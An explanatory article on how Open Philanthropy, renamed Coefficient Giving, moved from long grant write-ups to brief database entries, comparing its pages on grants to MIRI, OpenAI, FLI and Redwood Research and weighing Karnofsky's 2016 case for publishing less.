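# Open Philanthropy's move from detailed grant write-ups to brief grant entries

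## What Open Philanthropy published about its grants, and how that changed

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It funds work on global health, farm animal welfare, scientific research and the prevention of global catastrophes, and it is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. In its early years it published a long page about most of its grants. In these grant write-ups, staff explained why they had recommended the grant, what worried them about it and often how they planned to follow it up. In September 2016 Open Philanthropy stopped producing these write-ups by default. Its grant pages became shorter over the following years, and since mid-2025 it has relied on grant entries, which are database records of basic facts such as recipient, amount and date,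 with little or no reasoning.

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, and Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, started in 2011. Good Ventures has supplied most of the money. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion in total and had directed over $100 million from other donors in 2024. It says it began funding AI safety in 2015. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people seeking or giving money in the field, estimated that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and that Longview Philanthropy, the next largest funder on its list, gave about $60 million.

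### The write-up as the default, until 2016

Open Philanthropy's early publishing habits resembled GiveWell's. GiveWell exists mainly to tell the public where to donate, and small donors cannot question its analysts, so they have to judge its recommendations by the reasoning it publishes. Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, wrote that GiveWell offers its transparency as a key reason to follow its advice. He added that GiveWell deliberately looks for charities whose case it can make from information that it can disclose and others can verify. GiveWell could explain its choices in full partly because it selected charities this way.

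Open Philanthropy dropped that condition. It also had a different audience, since it recommended grants chiefly to one foundation, whose founders could ask its staff anything in private. Funding therefore did not depend on anyone reading the public pages, which were for philanthropists who might learn from the reasoning and critics who might find fault with it.

According to a standing page that it used before September 2016, Open Philanthropy generally published in-depth write-ups of its grants and found value in setting out both its hopes for a grant and its reservations. It did not aim to be exhaustive, and it allowed itself to write very little about some grants. Clear writing took staff time, and occasionally skipping a write-up saved some of that time without much harm to the larger purpose. In other cases there was a different obstacle, such as a grantee who was uncomfortable with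 what the staff would want to share.

Open Philanthropy wanted to be able to stay quiet in awkward cases without the silence "standing out as extremely unusual". Because it also skipped detailed write-ups merely to save time, a reader who saw a short page could not tell whether the reason was delicate. The reader could still tell that the page was an exception, because staff who had decided against a detailed write-up linked to the standing page to explain the decision.

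### The decision of September 2016

Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, announced the new policy in a blog post on 16 September 2016. He thought people, including Open Philanthropy's own staff, had confused two ideas. One was that funders should share a great deal of what they learn. The other was near-comprehensive information sharing, which means publishing enough for outsiders to understand and criticise the reasoning behind every decision. Karnofsky kept the first as a goal but gave up the second, saying that explaining grants now took more effort, that general readers offered few useful criticisms and that publicity carried risks in contested fields.

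As a result, Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about every grant and was cutting back its use of the word "transparency", which Karnofsky thought had "too strong a connotation of comprehensiveness". He preferred "openness" and "information sharing", and planned to revise the website to match. The choice of word had some practical importance, because a funder can fairly call itself open without giving its reasons for a particular grant, while calling itself transparent would invite complaints that it had left something out.

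Karnofsky also listed what Open Philanthropy would go on doing:

- write in detail about many grants, with a preference for those that best represented its thinking or seemed interesting or helpful to discuss;
- in most other cases, list the grant in its database with the date, amount and recipient, and a link to the focus area (its term for a field in which it makes grants);
- maintain a page for each focus area with the basic justification for working there and the strategy;
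- blog about important changes in its thinking, and publish annual reviews of past and planned work;
- publish notes of conversations with experts where these were useful and the expert agreed;
- share further information privately with people it trusted to keep it confidential.

Open Philanthropy could withhold even a grant's date, amount and recipient. Karnofsky gave three circumstances in which it might do so: the bare facts might reveal tactics on a contested issue to opponents, carry a serious risk of misinterpretation that would take long to correct, or expose Open Philanthropy to harassment. It would then generally delay publication "until and unless" it had settled on a good way to communicate about the grant. That wording allows an indefinite delay, though Karnofsky expected such cases to be rare. The database also excluded some grants, such as those on which staff advised Good Ventures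 in fields that Open Philanthropy did not cover.

He described all this as mainly a conceptual change that had happened gradually over several years, and called the specific actions "relatively minor" for the time being. That seems fair for September 2016, when Open Philanthropy still expected to publish more than any other funder it knew of and continued most of its other practices.

The commitment to keep writing was loose, however. Karnofsky promised detail about "many" grants in one passage and "a number of" them in another, while Open Philanthropy wrote "some" in the note it added to the top of its old standing page. These words are too vague for an outsider to hold the organisation to them later. After the default changed, a missing write-up was an ordinary outcome that staff did not have to explain, whereas under the old policy it was an exception and they were expected to give the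 reader at least a link.

### Who wrote the pages after 2016, and what they left out

The post also described a change in who wrote the public explanations of grants. Programme officers, the staff who run Open Philanthropy's work in a field, had previously written a single document that both recommended a grant internally and explained it to the public. By September 2016, other staff were writing the public version separately. This gave programme officers more time for their main job, but it meant that outsiders were no longer reading the internal case for a grant, only a later account written by someone else.

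The page for an October 2017 AI safety grant shows the new arrangement. Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, as general support, which funds a whole organisation rather than one project. On the page, Open Philanthropy named Nick Beckstead as the grant investigator, the staff member who examines a proposed grant and recommends it internally. It stated that Beckstead had reviewed the page but not written it, and that MIRI's staff had also reviewed it. Also in 2017, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing relationship disclosures, which were statements of personal or professional ties between its people and a grantee.

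In a later description of its standard process, from 2023 or after, Open Philanthropy said that once it had approved a grant, it considered whether to publish a page about it. If it decided to, the communications team drafted text explaining what the grant was for and why Open Philanthropy had made it. The grant investigator approved the draft, sometimes after edits, and could send it to the grantee for suggested corrections. Open Philanthropy then published the page, with a delay if the grantee wanted to put out a press release or finish a website first, or if the communications team had a backlog. Some pages covered a group of similar grants, such as the fellowships for university organisers.

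Open Philanthropy said that it published almost all its grants, and gave three kinds of reason for leaving one out:

- safety, for instance where a grantee lived under a government with a history of targeting people who run charitable projects;
- impact, where publicity would help political opponents prepare;
- privacy, where the grantee asked for it.

Two of the three grounds in Karnofsky's post were harassment and misinterpretation, which were risks to Open Philanthropy. The later grounds mostly concern the grantee, which makes them easier to sympathise with. But Karnofsky had written about delaying publication of the basic facts, and by this stage Open Philanthropy was describing grants that it did not publish at all. It was even more selective about contracts, publishing only some of those with a "grant-like" purpose, such as commissioned research on a priority topic.

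In 2023, Open Philanthropy also stopped naming the recipients of most grants to individuals on new grant pages, though it still listed the amount and focus area. It removed names from some older pages as well. For anyone studying the record, these removals matter more than the change to new pages, because a page from 2019, for example, may no longer read as it did when it was published.

The pages had become short even for large grants. Grilo (2024), in *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy's large grants*, took the largest grant in each of Open Philanthropy's 30 focus areas, as listed on its website on 17 February 2024, and counted the paragraphs of main text. The grants averaged $14.2 million in 2022 dollars. Their write-ups averaged two and a half paragraphs, and 23 of the 30 had just one. If Open Philanthropy had been saving its effort for the grants with the most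 money at stake, one would expect these write-ups to be the longest. But Karnofsky had never promised to choose which grants to explain in detail by their size, so the count alone does not show that Open Philanthropy broke a commitment.

By 2025 a typical grant page ran to a sentence or two. For example, Open Philanthropy reported a grant of $212,510 over two years to Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a group that studies global catastrophic risks, for a website with information on AI risk scenarios. It added one sentence saying that the project aimed to improve policy decisions by giving policymakers and researchers accessible information. Open Philanthropy did not say why it had picked this group or what doubts it had.

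### From grant pages to a database for each fund

The organisation stopped producing even these short pages in mid-2025. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says that it produced a page for most grants from 2012 until then, each with "a brief summary of the grantee's work". That describes the pages from 2025 well, but those from before September 2016 also set out the funder's reasoning and reservations. The current policy does not mention that Open Philanthropy ever published anything longer.

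Coefficient Giving adopted its present system in November 2025, when it launched a new website and turned its programmes into funds that other donors can join. Until then, as Open Philanthropy, it had kept one central database that listed each grant's title, organisation, focus area, amount and date. Each fund now has its own database. Coefficient Giving says that these include the vast majority of each fund's grants throughout its history, and that new entries usually appear within a few months of the grant. Some entries combine several similar grants. It still makes exceptions, which it calls rare, when publication could threaten a grantee's safety or privacy, or make its work much less effective.

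An entry in the new system holds roughly what a row in the old one did. *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026), a page on the outside reference site Longterm Wiki, reproduces the record of a $10 million grant to RAND, a policy research institute. The record gives the recipient, a short title, the amount, the month (September 2025) and the name of the fund. It also includes the start of a descriptive sentence, much like those on the old pages. The grant came after mid-2025, so the change was perhaps not quite as complete as the stated policy suggests.

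The records can still be used to calculate totals. The *ai safety funder bulletin* arrived at $400 million for 2025 by adding up the 226 public grants it counted in two funds, Navigating Transformative AI and Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities. Its compiler did not know how much AI safety money went out in grants that Coefficient Giving does not publish. Anyone repeating the calculation also has to know which funds to look in, which was unnecessary when a single list covered everything.

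Old links are less dependable. On 20 March 2026, Longterm Wiki retrieved the address it had on file for a 2023 grant to Blueprint Biosecurity, a group that works on pandemic prevention. The saved copy, *Coefficient Giving — Blueprint Biosecurity General Support (2023)*, contains Coefficient Giving's general list of its thirteen funds and does not mention the grant. This is only one address, but links to individual grant pages in other articles may well fail in the same way. Some of the older material is still available. Coefficient Giving links to the summaries from 2012 to mid-2025 from its page on publishing grants, and it moved Karnofsky's 2016 post to the new site with a warning that some of the content may be out of date.

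Coefficient Giving does not seem to have publicly explained why it stopped making grant pages. Its description of the current process mentions the change but gives no reason. The closest thing to an explanation is in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), where Coefficient Giving's director of communications recalled that the name Open Philanthropy, chosen in 2014, had signalled both openness to many causes and an unusual level of transparency. At the time, staff published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert and wrote candidly about the possible downsides of new hires. But "that kind of radical transparency didn't scale well" as the organisation grew. Both examples concern other kinds of publication, so reading the remark as an explanation for the end of grant pages requires some inference.

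Transparency was a lesser reason for the new name. Coefficient Giving put more weight on its growing work with donors other than Good Ventures, and on people repeatedly confusing it with better-known organisations. It said that openness and sharing its reasoning were still priorities but no longer "the centerpiece of our identity". Openness remains one of its four operating values, alongside ownership, calibration and inclusiveness. Karnofsky had wanted to use the word "transparency" less, but Coefficient Giving uses it again on the page that records the end of grant pages, where it describes balancing "our commitment to transparency" against the needs of grantees and practical considerations.

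## AI safety grant pages compared, from 2016 to 2022

MIRI is the most useful grantee for comparison, because Open Philanthropy published four pages on its general support for MIRI between 2016 and 2020. The pages became much shorter over that time, even as the grants became much larger. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* dates the first award to August 2016. MIRI announced it on 6 September, ten days before Karnofsky's post ended detailed write-ups as the default.

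### The 2016 write-up on MIRI

The page for this first grant, of $500,000, is about 4,200 words long. Open Philanthropy chose to write at length because it and others had found MIRI's work hard to assess, and because it expected donors to want a frank assessment. The page therefore shows a write-up at its most detailed and is probably not typical.

MIRI worked mainly on what it called Agent Foundations, theoretical research into how a highly reliable AI system would reason and make decisions. For the review, it sent Open Philanthropy five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. Four of the five concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to logical statements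 that would take too much computation to check. The fifth concerned how a system could reason reliably about computations like its own.

Four of the five MIRI results existed as papers or drafts, and two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers reviewed each of these. The advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. No outsider reviewed the remaining result, on "logical induction", because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risks, reviewed it after a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, and staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss their impressions. Open Philanthropy published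 the outside reviews of the three finished papers without the reviewers' names.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and, tentatively, that Agent Foundations had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might fund. The advisers thought the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI systems, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy compared the total output it had reviewed to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. It noted an exception, a paper that an outside reviewer considered technically impressive and that relatively few computer scientists could have produced.

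Open Philanthropy also reported that MIRI had predicted the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not the research had made substantial progress, unless they had far more time for discussion. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence about the research. Open Philanthropy replied that it had not found a compelling alternative, beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other researchers. These details gave readers some basis for deciding how much weight to give the verdict.

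Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for funding MIRI despite this verdict. It was unsure of its assessment, because few people were clearly qualified to judge the work and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic. It believed that MIRI increased the number of technical people interested in AI risk and the variety of their approaches. MIRI had also started a second research agenda, based on machine learning, which might turn out better. Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with drawing early attention to the value alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to act in line with human values. Part of the grant was meant to recognise the many hours that MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

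Open Philanthropy then listed its reservations:

- it remained unconvinced of the value of MIRI's technical research, which was MIRI's core work, after a great deal of effort to understand the case for it;
- it was not confident that MIRI would add much in machine learning, where its work would overlap more with standard research;
- it believed that MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, and that some staff had behaved unprofessionally;
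- MIRI had limited contact with academia and, apart from one recent hire, very little hands-on experience with machine learning.

Open Philanthropy thought it could make a case for any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. With $1.5 million a year for two years, MIRI could have hired four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy chose $500,000 because that amount would best signal its view that MIRI had substantial value but did not merit full funding. The sum was also close to what it expected to recommend for strong academic researchers in the field. Without this explanation, a reader might have mistaken the figure for an estimate of what MIRI needed.

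Open Philanthropy saw a "strong chance" of renewing the grant after a year. After two years, it would probably reassess MIRI in more depth. To renew then, it would likely need a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the relevance of Agent Foundations, impressive results from the machine-learning agenda, or some other new positive impact. The last condition is loose, but outsiders could at least look for the first two.

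Even this page omitted the detailed reasoning behind the technical verdict, which Open Philanthropy planned to add later, but it included plenty of criticism for MIRI to answer. MIRI (2016) told its readers that the reviews were "generally negative" and called the criticisms reasonable in general. But it argued that two of the criticised papers were more important than the reviewers thought, because they had led directly to logical induction, a more significant result. Prospective donors to MIRI could read both sides.

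### The renewals of 2017, 2019 and 2020

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* has about 470 words, most of them on what had changed since 2016. A machine-learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy considered outstanding had reviewed MIRI's logical induction work very positively, whereas in 2016 Open Philanthropy had found nobody of similar standing who was comparably enthusiastic. It had also made several more AI safety grants, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement. On balance it was still sceptical of MIRI's research.

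The new grant of $3.75 million over three years came to $1.25 million a year, not far below the $1.5 million that Open Philanthropy had decided against a year earlier. One anonymous review seems weak evidence for that increase. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it would not generally offer a comparable grant on the basis of this review alone, and said the review mattered because of the case Open Philanthropy had already made in 2016. Readers could at least identify the new evidence and argue about it, but Open Philanthropy set no tests on the page for the next renewal.

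The grant page also left out a condition of the grant. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) said that the increase depended on MIRI's ability to raise the other half of its budget from other supporters, while Open Philanthropy wrote only that it aimed to provide about half. MIRI also quoted an Open Philanthropy blog post that explained the limit as a way to keep grantees from depending too heavily on one funder.

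The 2019 page is about 160 words long and covers a grant of $2,652,500 over two years. Open Philanthropy listed some planned activities, such as workshops and internships, and said that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in its earlier write-ups. It added money to the grant in November 2019 and replaced the original amount on the page with the new total.

A committee had set the size of the grant. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains how this worked for several large grantees connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Members, who were staff and trusted outside advisers, read and discussed material from the grantees, then voted on how to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy averaged their votes. This may partly explain why the page was so short, since members could vote for similar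 amounts for different reasons and the average would not reflect any one person's argument.

Open Philanthropy was candid about why it needed a committee. It found it hard to decide how much each grantee should get, and it felt it was providing less oversight and vetting than it would like. It also believed that individual donors sometimes assumed its investigations had gone deeper than they had. This matters to anyone who treated an Open Philanthropy grant as a recommendation, but it appeared on a separate page that covered all these grantees and included no assessment of MIRI.

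In February 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended a $7,703,750 grant to MIRI, its largest to the organization up to then. The grant page is about 120 words long, and its wording is nearly the same as the 2019 page's.

| Grant to MIRI | Amount | Length of page | Reasons | Reservations | Tests for renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | About 4,200 words | Set out at length | Four main ones | Yes, for a reassessment after two years |
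| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | About 470 words | A positive review; less worry about seeming to endorse MIRI | Continued scepticism about the research | None |
| 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | About 160 words | Reference to earlier write-ups; committee's votes | By reference only | None |
| 2020 | $7.7 million over two years | About 120 words | Reference to earlier write-ups; committee's votes | By reference only | None |

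The two-year term of the last grant comes from the grantee's own account, MIRI (2020), which also reported that Open Philanthropy's support, including money still due from the 2019 grant, would cover roughly 60% of MIRI's predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021, above the usual limit of half. About $1.46 million of the new grant was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, and the rest from Open Philanthropy's main funders. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists its own share as $6,243,750, which matches. Without Delo's part, the support comes to about half of MIRI's budget, so Open Philanthropy may have applied its limit only to its main funders, though it did not say whether it had. MIRI later added that Open Philanthropy had ended the partnership with Delo and that other funders had supplied the money.

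A renewal can reasonably need less explanation than a first grant, and readers of the later pages could go back to the reasons from 2016 and 2017, but they could not find out whether the earlier tests had been met or dropped. In 2016 Open Philanthropy wrote that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support two or three years later without a stronger case for MIRI's research. By 2020, after that period had passed, it was giving far more money while describing the pros and cons as basically the same. Perhaps it thought the 2017 review had supplied the stronger case, or that MIRI's other contributions were sufficient. The 2020 page does not give enough information to tell.

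### The 2017 page on OpenAI

Open Philanthropy still published some long write-ups after the policy change. In March 2017 it wrote about 1,700 words on a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI laboratory. It went into this detail "largely because of" the grant's "size and unusual structure" (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance.

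Open Philanthropy justified the grant mainly by this partnership. It wanted to be closely involved with an industry organisation that was explicitly trying to develop transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. It expected such organisations to be essential for creating an environment where people could do good safety research, and for making that research respectable. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage work on alignment and future policy problems.

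Open Philanthropy expected readers to ask why the grant was so much larger than its others in AI safety. It wrote that it would be "prohibitively difficult to communicate our full thinking on this matter", but offered some of it:

- it was willing to spend a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large impact;
- if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk;
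- since plans for ten or more years ahead were so unreliable, a close relationship with OpenAI would be more useful than support for any particular line of research;
- OpenAI had other significant sources of revenue, so it would not depend too much on this grant.

Readers can dispute each of these points, which is an advantage over a page without reasons. But the points mostly explain why the grant was large, not why $30 million was the right amount. For its 2016 grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy gave the range it had considered and its reason for choosing a figure within it.

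The plans for follow-up were more specific. Open Philanthropy would ask whether the partnership had concretely changed OpenAI's activities or Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still a leading research group, and how far the two organisations agreed on AI risk. It planned an informal review each year and, if it was considering renewal, a more thorough one after three years. It would then mainly ask whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force for reducing AI risk, and whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one.

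Open Philanthropy also disclosed on the page that Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Elsewhere on the page, it wrote that it had relied heavily on its technical advisers' views in choosing OpenAI and DeepMind as the best-fitting organisations. Readers could therefore see that at least two of the advisers worked for the grantee, but not whether those two had advised on this choice.

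The page was long but had no section on risks or reservations. Open Philanthropy mentioned that it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely and would not be surprised by further disagreements. It did not discuss whether supporting a frontier laboratory could make AI more dangerous, an objection critics of the grant later raised.

### The Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research

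Before the policy change, Open Philanthropy also wrote at length about small grants. In March 2016 it recommended $100,000 to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a research and outreach group concerned with global catastrophic risks, and published about 1,400 words on the grant. FLI's plans included a news operation, a conference on AI safety and a campaign to discourage universities and cities from investing in nuclear weapons production.

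Open Philanthropy had been impressed by FLI's earlier conference on AI safety but had doubts about the new plans. It thought FLI's published content was not very likely to improve press coverage, and guessed that success with divestment would have only a weak effect on attitudes to nuclear weapons policy. It also thought it fairly likely that FLI could have raised most or all of the money elsewhere. Its follow-up questions included whether any university had shown more interest in divestment and whether the campaign had received media coverage. An outsider could have looked into both without Open Philanthropy's help.

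Open Philanthropy had been even more candid about its dealings with FLI in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), a page on an earlier grant of $1,186,000 to fund more AI safety research proposals. Staff wrote that, based on information from FLI, they had expected more very strong proposals than they found, and that it had sometimes been harder to communicate clearly because FLI was both a fundraiser and a partner. Staff also took the blame for a misunderstanding over the public announcement.

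In May 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended another $100,000 to FLI. It wrote two sentences about the grant, explaining what FLI did and that the money would mainly help it run a request for research proposals on AI risk. It did not report how the news operation or the nuclear campaign had gone. The grantee and amount were the same as in 2016, so they don't explain why the write-up was shorter, but the grant's narrower purpose and Open Philanthropy's familiarity with FLI may partly explain it. For a further $100,000 grant in 2019, Open Philanthropy again gave only a brief description of FLI and a reference to past support.

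The contrast is greater with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to Redwood of $10.7 million over 18 months, more than a hundred times the 2016 grant to FLI. The write-up was 49 words long. One sentence stated the grant, another described Redwood as focused on "aligning advanced AI with human interests", and a final line mentioned Open Philanthropy's 2021 support and the focus area.

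On the earlier page, which covers four grants in 2021 totalling $9.42 million, Open Philanthropy only called Redwood a new research institution and described its aim in a sentence. The page for a $5.3 million grant in 2023 was equally brief. The three pages cover about $25.4 million in grants, but on none of them did Open Philanthropy explain why it chose Redwood over other groups or mention any doubts. The references on MIRI's 2020 page eventually lead to a detailed assessment, while those between Redwood's pages lead only to more short descriptions. Staff may have investigated Redwood just as carefully as MIRI and recorded it all internally.

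### How common the short pages were

These examples contrast strongly but may be unrepresentative. Grilo's count of paragraphs in the write-up for the largest grant in each focus area is broader. Most had a single paragraph, but the seven longer ones averaged about seven paragraphs, so Open Philanthropy did explain a few of its largest grants at some length.

Grilo counted only paragraphs in the main text, leaving out headings and standard lines such as the grant investigator's name, the note on who had reviewed the page and references to earlier grants. Grilo also counted a bulleted list as one paragraph, however long it was. By these rules, the 2022 Redwood page has one paragraph. The rule on lists makes some detailed pages look shorter than they are, including the 2017 MIRI page, where two bullet points contain most of the reasoning.

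The count includes only one grant per area, so it is a poor guide to AI safety grants, and it omits smaller grants. It also covers a single date, so it cannot show when the pages became short. Grilo compared other funders and judged that write-ups by Longview Philanthropy and FLI were roughly as long as Open Philanthropy's. Write-ups by Effective Altruism Funds were usually one sentence long.

Length is also a weak proxy for information. Linch, a staff member at Effective Altruism Funds, objected in the comments that it is easy to write thousands of uninformative words, and that a better measure would be how much people know about a funder's work. Grilo agreed that word counts were far from ideal. Two of the grant pages partly support the objection, since Open Philanthropy explained a change of mind in 470 words on MIRI in 2017 but left a discussion of risks out of its 1,700 words on OpenAI.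 The objection is less persuasive for the shortest pages, because a single short paragraph that covers the amount, the recipient and the recipient's work has little room for reasons or doubts.

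## The argument for writing less, and the replies to it

In 2007, nine years before he ended detailed write-ups as the default, Karnofsky attacked large foundations for keeping the reasoning behind multimillion-dollar decisions confidential. He wrote in GiveWell's *Transparency, measurement, humility* that when he looked at them, all he saw was "a gigantic pile of the most unbelievably mind-blowing arrogance of all time". He thought deciding where to give was so hard that even Bill Gates would benefit from more outside perspectives.

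Readers objected almost at once. One replied that Gates already consulted advisory boards, staff and many other people. Another predicted that an open invitation would bring Gates a flood of scams and bad ideas, and doubted that the few good ones would justify the work of finding them. Karnofsky conceded that he had overstated how much foundations lose by missing out on feedback. But he did not withdraw his second complaint, that when foundations are secretive, individual donors lose the chance to learn from them.

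By 2014 Karnofsky no longer found it puzzling that foundations wrote so little. *Challenges of Transparency* (Karnofsky 2014) described many of the drawbacks he would cite two years later, including the weeks or even months that GiveWell spent negotiating drafts with grantees. He still judged that the benefits were greater, but he promised to think seriously about dropping the emphasis on transparency if that would do more good. In 2016 he decided that the drawbacks had come to outweigh the benefits. *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* (Karnofsky 2017) defended that decision at more length, and he answered critics in the comments.

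His argument for giving up near-comprehensive information sharing comes down to four premises:

1. Explaining every grant costs too much staff time.
2. Comments from strangers rarely change decisions.
3. Publication carries risks for grantees, for policy work and for the funder's reputation.
4. Explaining the big picture keeps most of the benefit of explaining every grant.

### Premise 1: explaining every grant costs too much staff time

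Karnofsky reported spending more than 70 hours on two blog posts about why the risks of advanced AI were an outstanding opportunity for philanthropists, and many other people also spent time on them. The posts still gave only a broad outline, because the full case rested on many long conversations with experts. As Open Philanthropy hired specialists and relied more on outside advisers, he saw a growing gap between its reasons for believing something and the reasons it could share efficiently.

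The 70 hours are good evidence that explaining a whole field takes a long time. They are weaker evidence about grant pages, which can refer to the general case for the field and cover only the choice of grantee, the amount and the main doubts. Open Philanthropy did roughly this for MIRI in 2017 in about 470 words. Those words may still have taken a long time to write, but Karnofsky did not estimate how many hours a typical write-up took.

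Karnofsky also pointed out that the old combined documents had helped staff record and track their own thinking. Once separate internal documents served that purpose, the public version was purely extra work. He thought the new process was more efficient overall. But Open Philanthropy had itself chosen the change that created this extra work, and its staff were still writing down their reasons. Publishing less saved only the work of making those reasons fit for outsiders to read.

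Some of that work had value of its own. In 2014 Karnofsky wrote that much of the time spent on public writing went to "refining and checking our thinking", and that grantees often corrected GiveWell on key points while discussing a draft. Staff can do some of the refining by writing an internal document, but they do not get the grantee's corrections unless the grantee sees it.

Another funder's experience gives this premise some independent support. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made mostly small grants for work on AI safety and other long-term risks, used to publish detailed reasons for its grants. (Its managers announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that they were winding it up.) In 2020 it made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023 it made 263, worth about $9.1 million, and its managers generally spent three to ten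 hours a week on it. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), the outgoing chair, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the fund had stopped requiring detailed reports because it was overwhelmed with applications.

The chair had hoped that individual managers would keep publishing reports voluntarily. With one exception, they did not, and in hindsight the chair thought it obvious that they would need active encouragement. This seems relevant to Open Philanthropy, which also made detailed write-ups optional while expecting to keep producing many of them.

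Other parts of the comparison with the Long-Term Future Fund are less favourable to Open Philanthropy. The *ai safety funder bulletin* counted 226 public AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025, somewhat fewer than the fund made in its busy year, but they averaged about $1.8 million, while the fund's averaged about $35,000. A commenter from Manifund, another grantmaker, estimated that in 2024 Open Philanthropy had around 120 staff across all its programmes and that EA Funds, the fund's parent organisation, had about two. A day spent explaining a grant adds noticeably to the cost of a $35,000 grant but is close to negligible for a $1.8 million one, unless the people who can write the explanation are extremely scarce.

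The fund had also tried something between a detailed write-up and none. In November 2019 its managers were too busy to write at their usual length, so Habryka (2019), in *Long-Term Future Fund*, gave short reasons for each of 15 grants. The smallest was $10,000 for Joe Collman to study a technique for AI safety. Habryka explained in about 80 words that the fund had relied mostly on referrals and testimonials, that much of the trust came from the researcher who would guide the project, and that the sum was small. This explanation is useful because a reader could reasonably object to funding someone on that basis. Open Philanthropy's 49 words on its $10.7 million grant to Redwood Research contained nothing comparable. A shortage of time is therefore a good reason for shorter pages, but it does not explain why the pages gave no reasons.

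### Premise 2: comments from strangers rarely change decisions

Karnofsky was most surprised that, after nearly a decade of publishing detailed reasoning, he was "hard-pressed to think of cases" where a public comment from an unexpected source had raised an important new consideration and changed his mind. Open Philanthropy did get valuable criticism, but it came from a fairly small number of people who followed the work closely, knew the subject well and usually had some relationship with the staff. He compared this to academia, where outsiders to a field seldom persuade the specialists. He did not assume that the outsiders were wrong, and acknowledged that Open Philanthropy might be at fault for failing to learn from them.

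He also raised an awkward alternative explanation, that he might have valued public discussion more as an outsider who needed information than as an insider who could get it privately. He thought this was partly true, but less important than the reasons he had given.

Two commenters argued that he was overlooking some of the benefits of publishing. One, whom he addressed as John, described a sequence in which a funder publishes its work, some readers become highly informed about it, and a few of them get to know the staff. By the time they offer useful criticism they are no longer strangers, but they would never have become insiders without the public material. The other, whom he addressed as Michael, added that if people stop counting as "the public" once they start a private conversation, public discussion will look useless almost by definition.

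John supported the argument with a comparison to Y Combinator, a start-up investor that reads every application sent through its website. Other investors also have a contact address, but they mostly back companies that come with a personal referral, so founders with good ideas don't bother writing to it. These investors would be wrong to conclude from the poor proposals they receive that open applications cannot work. Similarly, people with something useful to tell Open Philanthropy may have assumed that commenting on its blog was a waste of time.

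Karnofsky accepted that the chain was possible and had sometimes happened. But he thought it called for "sharing enough thinking to get potentially helpful people interested", which is far less than explaining everything. He was less convinced that better invitations would help, because Open Philanthropy had already published lists of questions and asked readers for ideas. Many sharp people had responded, and their comments had helped him see which of his premises were most controversial. But he didn't think people without a lot of context would often raise something new.

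This is a good answer to anyone who wants near-comprehensive information sharing. It also commits Open Philanthropy to putting enough thinking on a page to interest a potential critic, and it is hard to see how a one-sentence description of the grantee could do that. Karnofsky himself wondered how the next generation of informed critics would develop if all the substantive conversations took place in private.

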